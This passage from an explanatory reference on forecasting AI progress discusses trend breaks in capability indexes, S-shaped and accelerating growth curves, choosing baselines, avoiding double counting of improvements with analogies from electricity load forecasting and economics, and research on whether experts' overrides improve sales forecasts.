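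When they applied the method to the real scores, they estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. Their threshold for detecting a speed-up was 2, so the method would have narrowly missed the best-documented acceleration in AI. They also found that a straight-line forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models, because even a doubled rate takes time to open a large gap.

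### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported an apparent speed-up in its own models' progress. It had built a version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above the trend line of its earlier models. Anthropic fitted two joined lines to the scores, placing the break at each of the three previous models in turn. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the break was placed.

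Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) give another pair of estimates in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They read the scores off Anthropic's graph and measured the rate of progress directly between two models. They wanted to know whether Mythos met their proposed alarm level for AI-accelerated AI research, which is set at five times the normal rate for at least three months.

| Method | Earlier rate, points a year | Later rate, points a year | Ratio |
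|---|---|---|---|
| Joined lines, break at Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Straight from Opus 4.5 to Mythos | 16.4 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Straight from Opus 4.6 to Mythos | 16.4 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| Joined lines, break at Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

All four ratios describe the same model. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 61 days before it announced Mythos, so a single new model determines the later slope in the last row. That slope would have been about half as steep if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later. Over 61 days, a one-point error in the score changes the rate by 6 points a year.

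The score of Mythos was itself uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it, so few of them could show how capable it was. Anthropic tried leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break on the day it comes out. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards by an amount that varied greatly with the method, and that it did not know whether the new slope would last. (It attributed the gains to human research and not to AI labour.)

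A model's distance from the old trend line is a steadier measure than the ratio, because it doesn't depend on the gap between two release dates. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos, it fitted a line of 13.6 points a year to its models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead, and Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, so its score can't show whether progress at the frontier has sped up, though some people took it as a sign that Mythos had been an outlier. A forecaster needs scores from the next frontier models to tell.

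Epoch AI's public table has no score for Mythos Preview, but it includes Anthropic's later models. A line from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Opus 4.6 rises by 14.7 points a year. Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, scored 2.5 points above that line's extension, or two months ahead of it. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly less than Fable 5, and by then the line had nearly reached Anthropic's best score. If the new rate had been 67 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 20 points between early April and late July.

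The public and internal indexes use different benchmarks, and each model's score is uncertain, so a modest change in slope is still possible. But the later scores look much more like a one-time jump equal to a few months of progress than a lasting rate two to four times the old one. Part of Anthropic's gain may also have come from catching up with competitors, which can speed up one company's progress for a while without changing the industry's trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, scored slightly higher on the public index.

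### Curves that level off

Some researchers think AI progress will soon slow down instead. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models. Such a curve starts like an exponential, is steepest at its midpoint and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR had also fitted this kind of curve and found the midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

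They reached such a different answer partly because they measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5, and 180 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160. In minutes, the second error is four times as large as the first. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is much larger, because the prediction is off by a factor of two. Fitting in minutes therefore makes the curve match the newest models closely, while the earlier years of growth have almost no effect on it. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues say this comparison isn't fair, because they fitted the two curves in different ways and tested both on the data they had used to fit them.

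A forecaster can check the simple S-curve against later data, because its ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. Record horizons were about 91 minutes in April 2025 and 137 minutes in August, so the ceiling should be around three and a half hours. METR estimated 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20. It then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same week as the paper. METR had revised its tasks in between, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but the revision seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

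Ge and colleagues give a second model with more theory behind it. They treat a time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for its ability to reason. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential for a long time, because each curve takes off as the one before it flattens, and that growth stops when the last one levels off. They estimate midpoints of November 2024 for the base-model curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

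As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, this plateau depends on the assumption that no third technology will follow the two in the model. If another one arrives, growth continues. Extending the exponential line in effect assumes that another always will. The disagreement is therefore about how regularly new sources of progress appear, which can't be settled with 15 time horizons.

So far, the evidence counts against an early plateau. Up to July 2026, the second model predicts about the same growth as a seven-month doubling time. The newest model in the paper's data had a time horizon of 2.7 hours in November 2025, so that growth rate gives about three and a half hours for February 2026, far below METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their index predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, so a plateau in horizons should also appear in the ECI.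 Epoch AI's record ECI score of June 2026 was within a point of its straight trend line. But the two forecasts diverge only after that date, so the score does not test the later plateau.

### Curves that reach infinity

Some people also argue that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Suppose that AI systems will one day complete tasks of any length at least as reliably as skilled people do. Such a system would have an unlimited time horizon, but an exponential is finite on every date, however short its doubling time. If the system arrives on a particular date, the horizon must have outgrown every exponential before then. People who find this convincing often add that each doubling should be easier than the last, because long tasks have much in common. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two.

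The argument holds if its premise is true, but it can't be used to predict when growth will accelerate. Horizons could double at a constant rate for years before accelerating, or they could jump at the end. The premise is also open to question, because skilled people fail at long projects too. If an expert completes only half of the projects that take a year, an AI that is exactly as good has a time horizon of one year, not an infinite one. Even without acceleration, horizons may reach very long tasks soon enough that the difference is unimportant. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes between seven and eight doublings, or about two and a half years at four months per doubling.

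Measurements give the argument some support up to 2024 but little since then. Epoch AI found that horizons had grown faster than a single exponential since 2023, but two straight lines on a logarithmic scale predicted the later data at least as well as a curve that kept bending upward. The ECI's steady rise of 14 points a year also suggests that the rate changed once rather than repeatedly.

METR's horizon estimates may not be able to settle the question, because METR is running out of tasks that the best models can't complete. Anterola and colleagues note that only a few remained in its set by May 2026. When a model completes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a handful of the longest ones. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which is where an exponential and a hyperbola differ most.

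### Which years to use as the baseline

A forecaster who keeps refitting the trend to recent data can miss a large acceleration altogether. Suppose an index gains 10 points in the first year, and each year's gain is 25% larger than the last. The forecaster will report a break in the trend if progress is at least twice as fast as the baseline.

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to the year before | Ratio to year 1 |
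|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 1.25 | 2.44 |

If the baseline is always the previous year, the ratio stays at 1.25 and the forecaster never reports a break, whereas a baseline fixed at the first year reveals the break in year 5. Anterola and colleagues therefore want any official alarm level to use a fixed baseline window. They consider two windows, 2018 to 2024 and 2024 alone. The longer window gives a more precise slope, but the slope for 2024 alone is probably steeper because progress was already speeding up, and a steeper baseline makes the alarm harder to set off.

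In the real data, the current rate of 14 points a year is about 70% faster than Epoch's rate before April 2024, but no faster than the rate over a window that starts in September 2024. A person who says that AI progress "is accelerating" could be using either baseline.

It seems best for a forecaster to keep two baselines. The first is the recent rate, about 14 points a year on the ECI, and it is the one to use for forecasts. Predicting next year's models from the rate of 2022 and 2023 would ignore a change that has now lasted about two years. The second is a fixed baseline for judging claims of acceleration, which the forecaster should write down, with its dates, when somebody proposes a mechanism. If the baseline is refitted as new models come out and the mechanism works gradually, each new fit will include a little more of its effect, and the person who predicted the acceleration will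 appear to have been wrong.

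## Which improvements does the past trend already contain?

After choosing a baseline, a forecaster has to decide whether a proposed mechanism adds anything to it. Forecasters can easily double count improvements, because each new one looks like an addition to what exists now.

In 2025, for example, some people expected better reinforcement learning (RL) environments to cause a jump in AI capability. An environment might be a buggy program with tests that show whether a model has fixed the bug. AI companies had greatly increased the computing power they used for RL, but supposedly with poor environments, because good ones were hard to get quickly. Once they had good ones, the argument went, progress would rise well above the trend.

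### Why Greenblatt expected no jump

In his September 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt agreed that better environments would drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, but he didn't expect them to push progress above the trend.

Greenblatt thinks that long, steady trends come from many advances, many of which seem huge to the people who make them. Together they produce only the usual rate of progress, and without them progress would have slowed. So when people inside AI companies are excited about several new ideas, a forecaster should expect the trend to continue. If nobody had promising ideas, Greenblatt would take that as a sign of a coming slowdown. He thinks the supply of ideas has kept up because the effort going into AI has grown exponentially.

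Greenblatt also thinks that AI companies had been acquiring better environments all along, and that this explained a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. Forecasters call such a source of progress "priced in". This premise matters a lot to his case, but he gave little direct evidence for it. A year later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described something similar in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). After the model had learned from general text, DeepSeek trained it further with standard methods and put nearly all its effort into producing better tasks and environments. It credited these with essentially all of the gains from that stage. The report makes Greenblatt's premise more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it is one company's account of its own model from a later period.

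Greenblatt's remaining premise is that when a company puts more effort into environments, it takes that effort from other work that was probably almost as useful. Suppose a team can gain 5 points on a capability index by building environments, or 4 points by improving another part of training. Moving the team to environments then adds only 1 point. AI companies have always shifted effort like this, so the trend already includes the benefits. DeepSeek's account is less helpful to Greenblatt here, because it put the return on extra work on data and environments far above the return on new training algorithms. If the alternatives are that poor, a company that switches keeps most of the gain.

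### The objections he considered

One objection is that the recent trend contains little of the benefit from better environments, because companies had only recently started to improve them or because the work takes a long time to produce results. Greenblatt replied that companies would still have to divert the effort from other work. He conceded that progress would beat the trend if companies had so far missed most of the value of good environments and environments were a much better use of resources than anything else. But he called this a specific hypothesis with little public evidence for it.

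His figures for what companies could afford also suggest a gradual effect. The biggest AI companies were spending up to tens of billions of dollars in 2025. A twentieth of that could easily be a billion dollars, which would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. But if people have to do most of the building, spending that much well takes time.

Another objection is that AI systems would soon be able to build good environments themselves, and that progress would then surge. Greenblatt answered that AI systems will be able to help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone, so the benefit should arrive in stages. He guessed that AI systems would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to build environments mostly on their own, which he expected in about three years. He accepted that AI systems that improve their own training tasks could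 make progress faster than exponential. A reader asked why he didn't give this possibility more weight, since he himself expected substantial gains from automated construction. His argument that the benefit will arrive in stages seems to be the least secure of his replies, because it depends on how useful partial automation turns out to be.

Greenblatt had a firmer answer to people who thought companies would speed up once they stopped bungling their largest training runs. Companies keep moving to bigger clusters of chips, so by the time they have learned to train well at one size, they are already attempting the next. More importantly, he couldn't imagine that avoiding mistakes would be worth more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the benefit of better methods. If mistakes wasted more than that, a company would do better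 to train at a quarter of the size until it had solved its problems. He equated a fourfold increase with about half a year of progress, which implies that effective compute was growing about 16-fold a year.

The last objection concerned a rumoured advance at OpenAI in checking answers that are hard to score automatically. OpenAI had apparently used it to reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and some people expected it to speed up progress generally. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering, though he added that three months of progress "feels huge from the inside". Google DeepMind had done about as well there, probably without that method, so the whole field must have been close to the result.

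### A formula for what is new

Greenblatt gives no formula. The following one, made up for this reference, shows what somebody has to believe in order to forecast faster progress from a promising idea:

expected progress = s + k(V − V̄)

Here s is the trend rate. V is the total gain a forecaster expects over the next year from the candidate improvements visible today, with each weighted by its chance of working. V̄ is the same quantity at a typical date in the baseline window. k is the share of the gain that remains after subtracting what the same people and chips would have achieved elsewhere.

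The formula follows from assuming that each year's progress is a background amount b plus kV. Average progress over the baseline window is then s = b + kV̄, so b = s − kV̄, and substituting this for b in b + kV gives the formula. The trend already includes the usual yield from the usual number of promising ideas, so only a difference from the usual can change the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster in a field that gains 14 points a year writes down the following candidates, with invented numbers.

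| Candidate | Chance of working this year | Gain if it works | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better RL environments | 60% | 8 points | 4.8 |
| Better machine-written training text | 40% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| New model design | 5% | 24 points | 1.2 |
| All candidates (V) | | | 8.0 |

Adding the full 8 points from today's list to the 14-point trend gives a forecast of 22 points. But if a typical year in the baseline window began with candidates worth 6 points, and half of any gain displaces other work, the forecast is 14 + 0.5 × (8 − 6), or 15 points. That is less than a month of progress above the trend. If today's list were worth only 4 points, the forecast would be 13, even though the ideas on it might all be good.

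V̄ is hard to estimate because few people wrote down what they expected from the ideas of 2023, and people remember successful ideas better than failed ones. A forecaster who compares today's full list of ideas with the past successes they remember will underestimate V̄ and so expect faster-than-trend progress every year. One remedy is to look up which ideas researchers were excited about one and two years ago, including those that failed. Without such a check, it seems best to assume that V equals V̄.

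V̄ also depends on the baseline window. If Greenblatt is right about late 2024 and 2025, the current ECI trend of 14 points a year already includes the usual gains from better environments, but the slower trend before April 2024 mostly doesn't. A forecaster can start from the older trend and add an effect for environments, or start from the newer trend without adding one.

### Where the formula fails

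The formula assumes the future will resemble the baseline window except for the list of candidates, which isn't true of a mechanism outside past experience. With nuclear weapons, V was so much larger than V̄ that the forecast depended almost entirely on the physics. The formula also gives only an average, which can mislead when one candidate has a small chance of a very large gain. A 1% chance of gaining 700 points adds 7 to V, but by far the most likely gain is zero, so a forecaster should report such a possibility separately.

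Ideas may also start to arrive faster. V contains only the ideas people can already see, so the formula assumes that others will turn up during the year at the usual rate. More researchers and bigger budgets could raise that rate, but both grew in every year of the baseline. They would have to grow faster than before to push progress above the trend. If their growth slowed, progress could fall below the trend even with an unusually good list of ideas.

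The formula fails most seriously when there is feedback, meaning that each gain makes the next one easier. The rate s then rises as progress continues, so a forecaster can't represent it by adding a fixed amount to a constant rate. Greenblatt's example of AI systems that build their own training environments would be one case, and AI systems that do AI research would be a larger one.

### How electricity forecasters avoid double counting

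ISO New England, which runs the power system in six US states, ran into double counting through its capacity market, where it pays power stations in advance for promising to be available. It also pays energy-efficiency programmes, because replacing enough old light bulbs can reduce peak demand as reliably as a power station can meet it. But the new bulbs also lower the region's recorded demand. If ISO New England fitted a trend to recorded demand and then counted the bulbs as supply, it would count them twice, and the region would buy too little capacity.

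ISO New England's *2025 Load Forecast Enhancements* (2025) describes the remedy it had been using, an add-back that it calls "reconstitution".

1. Estimate how much electricity the efficiency measures saved in the past, and add it back to recorded demand. The result, called gross load, is the demand that would have occurred without the measures.
2. Fit the forecasting model to gross load.
3. Forecast the future savings separately, and subtract them to get the demand that will actually occur.

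ISO New England (2020) did this hour by hour, for the region and for each state, and also added back the output of rooftop solar panels.

Suppose recorded demand has been flat while savings grew by 200 megawatts (MW) a year. Gross load, which is demand before savings, has therefore grown by 200 MW a year. If savings now start growing by 250 MW a year, demand will fall by 50 MW a year. Subtracting the whole 250 MW from the flat trend would count 200 MW twice, because the trend already includes that much yearly growth in savings. If n is the past yearly change in recorded demand, e is the past yearly growth in savings and e′ is its future growth, the correct forecast for the yearly change in demand is n − (e′ − e). This has the same form as the formula for AI progress, with a minus sign because savings reduce demand.

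An error in the estimate of past savings carries over into the forecast of gross load. Rojo (2020), in *Impact of the Revised EE Reconstitution Methodology on the EE Forecast*, explains that since 2010, ISO New England had been adding back all the savings that programmes reported. However, the programmes kept installing more savings than they had sold in the capacity market, and some older measures could no longer take part in that market. ISO New England was therefore adding back savings that it wasn't counting as supply, which made its forecast of gross load too high. A correction based on the amounts sold would have lowered the 2020 forecast of efficiency savings by 572 MW for that year and by 973 MW from 2023 onwards, and lowered the load forecast by a corresponding amount.

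In 2025, ISO New England stopped using the add-back for nearly everything except some capacity auctions already under way. Its new models include variables that follow long-term changes in how people use electricity, including efficiency. The company chose to leave the effect in the trend even though it had detailed records of what it had paid for. It had grown concerned about the assumptions needed to turn seasonal commitments into hourly savings, and traditional efficiency measures were shrinking anyway.

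### Do the AI data allow an add-back?

To do the same for RL environments, a forecaster would need to know how many of the ECI's 14 points a year have come from improving them. Several researchers have tried to divide AI progress among its sources, but mostly by measuring how much computation each improvement saves. A new method that reaches the same score with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain.

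Even the total is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that better methods and data together increase efficiency tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He points out that a tenfold rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two models' designs don't look nearly different enough to explain that.

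In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of such gains, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold in total from 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models and replaced modern components with older ones to see how much more computation each replacement required. Most of the changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but combining all the changes in one model gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because their effects partly overlapped. A forecaster who used the separate gains to remove these improvements from the past trend would therefore remove too much.

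Gundlach and colleagues explained most of the rest with two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, the basis of current language models. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the required performance. The other was a better split of the training budget between model size and amount of text. At 2023 budgets, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold and attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. They reached these figures by extrapolating their LSTM results to budgets more than 100,000 times larger, so the exact values are not very reliable.

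If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, Greenblatt's picture of a trend made of many advances needs a correction. They call progress "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. But a single old idea can still produce years of steady gains if companies keep training larger models with it. Double counting remains a mistake in that case, though the trend then depends more on growth in computing power and less on new ideas.

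The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each input activates only part of the network. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, so the yearly gain is zero. A forecaster has to choose the baseline before adding either figure to a trend.

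These experiments held the training data fixed, and data may well matter more than design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author in September 2026, combined typical model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025 with typical training text from the same years. Over that period, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better design a 3.7-fold gain. A simple sum of a data effect and a design effect explained 88% of the variation in scores across the combinations.

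However, multiplying the two gains gives about 44-fold, while the joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Removing the 12-fold data gain first leaves 1.25-fold for design, so data account for 92% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Removing the design gain first leaves about fourfold for data, or 52% of the progress. The order is arbitrary, so an add-back that depends on it this much can't support a precise forecast.

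Patel and his co-author also used very small models, and they suspect that larger models depend less on carefully selected text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites training runs by the chipmaker Nvidia that used about 5,000 times as much computation. Three sets of training text led to average test scores of 53.2, 57.0 and 60.1 in those runs. The 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the new network component that the paper proposes. So data still made a large difference at that size, but comparing one component with three datasets doesn't measure data's share of all progress.

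*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 released models on a broad knowledge and reasoning test with the computation used to train them. It attributes 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to computation, which rose nearly 5,000-fold among the top models in the data. Shared improvements in method had only as much effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation. But the data end in March 2025, and the best late model in them, GPT-4.5, is not a reasoning model. Ho points out that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data are probably the reason.

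None of these studies measures progress in reinforcement learning, the part of training at issue in the argument about RL environments. Dwarkesh leaves it out, even though many of the gains of the last two years came from it. Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate how fast training after the general-text stage has improved. The nearest figure is for early reasoning models, whose gains on some tests seem equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training computation. That figure covers the whole change to reasoning, including both environments and algorithms, and it may not be meaningful to separate the two. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by chance, and he credits better data for much of that improvement.

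A forecaster can still put rough limits on the effect. Suppose better environments have contributed between a tenth and a half of the ECI's 14 points a year, and that their contribution is about to double. The doubling would add between 1.4 and 7 points a year if it displaced no other work, and half as much if displaced work offset half the gain. The uncertainty is large, but anyone who predicts that the overall rate will double would have to argue that environments will soon contribute far more than twice what they did before.

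### DeepSeek's low price

The DeepSeek panic of January 2025 was an argument about whether a surprising result was already part of the trend. DeepSeek had reported that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million, and American technology shares fell sharply because that seemed so cheap. The figure covered less than many people assumed. The policy analyst Gregory Allen explained in congressional testimony that it included only the final training run, which took 2,788,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour, and left out the hundreds of earlier experiments.

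Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the price was normal. AI companies constantly find ways to reach the same performance for less money, which he calls "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 2, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he put the combined effect at about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by enough to account for another factor of two in cost. A model like V3 would therefore be on trend if it cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier.

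Amodei had reason to want this conclusion. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for tighter American controls on chip exports to China when many people saw DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. He also chose both factors in the calculation himself. But other people can check his fourfold rate, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two other estimates, both about threefold a year.

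The programmer Simon Willison noted that Amodei's essay also gives the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, and if it means $45 million, about eight times. Both are within Amodei's estimate. Without his allowance for V3's lower quality, the trend would imply only a fourfold saving, and V3 would have been a modest three to six months early. The comparison is rough because the two companies may not have counted the same costs.

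Mertens and colleagues later estimated that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Microsoft specialised in small models, where such ratios tend to be larger, so its higher figure doesn't make it the better developer. But the estimates don't support the idea that DeepSeek was far ahead of everyone else.

A cheap model can be on trend even if the method behind it is new. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first studying worked examples. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong copy of the essay, asked whether the big American companies already knew how to do this or whether Amodei was playing it down. A forecaster has to ask whether the leading companies already knew about any published method. If they had been using it in secret, the record scores already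 reflected it, even though outsiders learned of it only when it was published.

### Two per cent a year

US economic output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. Electricity, computers and the internet transformed work during that time, but the growth rate hardly changed. The economist Charles Jones discusses what this implies for AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In an earlier presentation, Jones suggested that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. On the most pessimistic view he considers, AI is the latest of these inventions and will keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

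Nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without electricity. Growth might have fallen to 1%, or other inventions might have filled the gap. The forecast depends on whether AI is the same sort of invention as electricity, not on which of these is true. If it is, and it arrives at the usual time after the last such invention, the best forecast is 2% growth.

The past trend already includes some automation, because machines have been taking over human tasks throughout the period. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Adding the benefits of ordinary automation to the 2% trend therefore counts them twice.

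Jones still considers it "distinctly possible" that AI, unlike electricity, will accelerate growth if machines become able to do everything that people can do, which no earlier technology came close to doing. He expects the tasks that are still hard to automate to delay that acceleration. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

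Growth has also varied around the steady average. Syverson (2026) notes that American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. A more recent rise, from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, would make income per person 7% higher after a decade if it lasted. A nine-year boom barely changes a 150-year average, so the long trend can look undisturbed even though extending it in 1995 would have produced a ten-year forecast that was too low.

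## Do experts improve a forecast when they override it for a stated reason?

A forecaster who has avoided double counting may still have a specific reason to expect the next few years to differ from the past. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a good reason to override a formula in the 1950s. A sociologist uses a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality to estimate a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist should clearly abandon that estimate after learning that the professor has just broken his leg.

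Meehl's example came out of a dispute over whether clinicians should predict patients' behaviour from statistics or judge each patient as a unique case. He mostly favoured statistics, and later research has tended to find formulas somewhat more accurate than clinicians. The broken leg is an exception because it is so rare that the formula's data contain hardly any examples of it, it nearly settles the question whatever the professor's personality, and a doctor can confirm that it has happened.

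Most mechanisms that people propose for faster AI progress have none of these features. Promising ideas for training better models turn up every year, so the past data already include many of them. Each improves one part of a long process, so its effect on the overall rate is uncertain. People also disagree about whether the change has happened at all, as they did in 2025 over whether AI companies already had good RL environments. A blockade that cut off most of the world's advanced chips would be much closer to a broken leg, but it would slow progress. This may be a general difference between slowdowns and speedups, since a single obstacle can be enough to prevent something, while no single favorable change guarantees that it will happen.

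Overriding too often can reduce accuracy far more than the occasional good override improves it. Suppose the professor goes to the cinema on 90 nights out of 100, and a broken leg keeps him home on one of the other ten. A sociologist who predicts he will go every night except that one is right 91 times. If the sociologist also overrides the formula on 19 other nights, for reasons unrelated to whether he goes, the score falls to about 76.

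### Sales planners and their computers

Companies that make or sell goods routinely override forecasts. A computer extrapolates each product's past sales, and then planners change some of the forecasts because they know about a promotion, a price change or the weather. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies to see whether the changes helped. One company made medicines, one made food, one made household cleaning products, and the fourth was a retailer.

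An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the details. Most of the forecasts came from the retailer, whose planners left about nine in ten unchanged. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of theirs. That leaves somewhat more than 12,000 overrides, which is still a large sample. The table shows the errors in these cases as percentages of actual sales. A change went in the wrong direction if, for example, the planners raised a forecast that was already too high.

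| Planners' change | Average error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

The very poor results of the retailer's upward changes are an unfair measure of its planners' forecasting. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) explain in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling the result a forecast. The manufacturers' upward changes are a better test. They slightly reduced the median error but raised the average error, because a minority of them made the forecasts much worse. About a third went in the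 wrong direction, and another third went in the right direction but too far.

Fildes and Goodwin report that overrides reduced the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes. The 20-point figure seems to be the average for the downward changes alone. The gain from a ban would have been about 9 points if averaged, like the 3.6-point figure, over all the forecasts that planners changed, which is still two and a half times the actual gain.

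Larger changes were also more likely to be in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward changes the shares were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think that a big change takes some courage, so planners make one only when they have good information, while many small changes are just tweaks. However, planners also exaggerated the effect of news more when they thought it was important. Large upward changes were therefore usually in the right direction but often too big.

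The way researchers measure errors probably makes upward changes look worse than they are. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can miss by 300%. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) concludes that many common error measures are unsuitable for judging these overrides. The manufacturers' upward changes went in the wrong direction only six percentage points more often than their downward ones, and that measure doesn't have this problem.

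Planners could also have been right about an event but wrong about its date. Fildes and colleagues checked this by looking at the next forecast change after one in the wrong direction. If a promotion had only worked later than expected, that next change should nearly always have been in the right direction. But among the manufacturers' changes that followed a wrong-direction one, 33% were wrong again, which is about the usual rate. For upward changes, the figure was 43%. People who predict an AI speed-up that doesn't arrive can also say they were only early, and checking whether their next forecast does any better would help test that claim.

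A newer analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), applied a common procedure to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes, especially large ones, typically improved it. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the computer lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

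A prediction that AI will progress faster than its trend is an upward adjustment to a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of such adjustments to optimism, partly picked up from enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. Staff at an AI company who are excited about a new training method are in much the same position. But many people who predict faster AI progress are afraid of it, so they may not share this bias.

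### Does having to give a reason help?

People can easily find reasons for an event after it happens. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story from December 2003, on the day news broke that American forces had captured Saddam Hussein. The price of US government bonds rose, and Bloomberg attributed the rise to the capture. Half an hour later the price fell, and Bloomberg gave the same explanation.

In an experiment, researchers can tell good reasons for an override from bad ones because they know what is in the data. Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, asked people to forecast sales-like series that followed regular patterns except during occasional events such as promotions. The events were too infrequent for a statistical method to estimate their effects reliably, so people should have had an advantage. They should have accepted the statistical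 forecast in normal periods and adjusted it when an event was coming. Instead, they tended to change the statistical forecasts when these were highly reliable and ignore them when they would have been ideal starting points.

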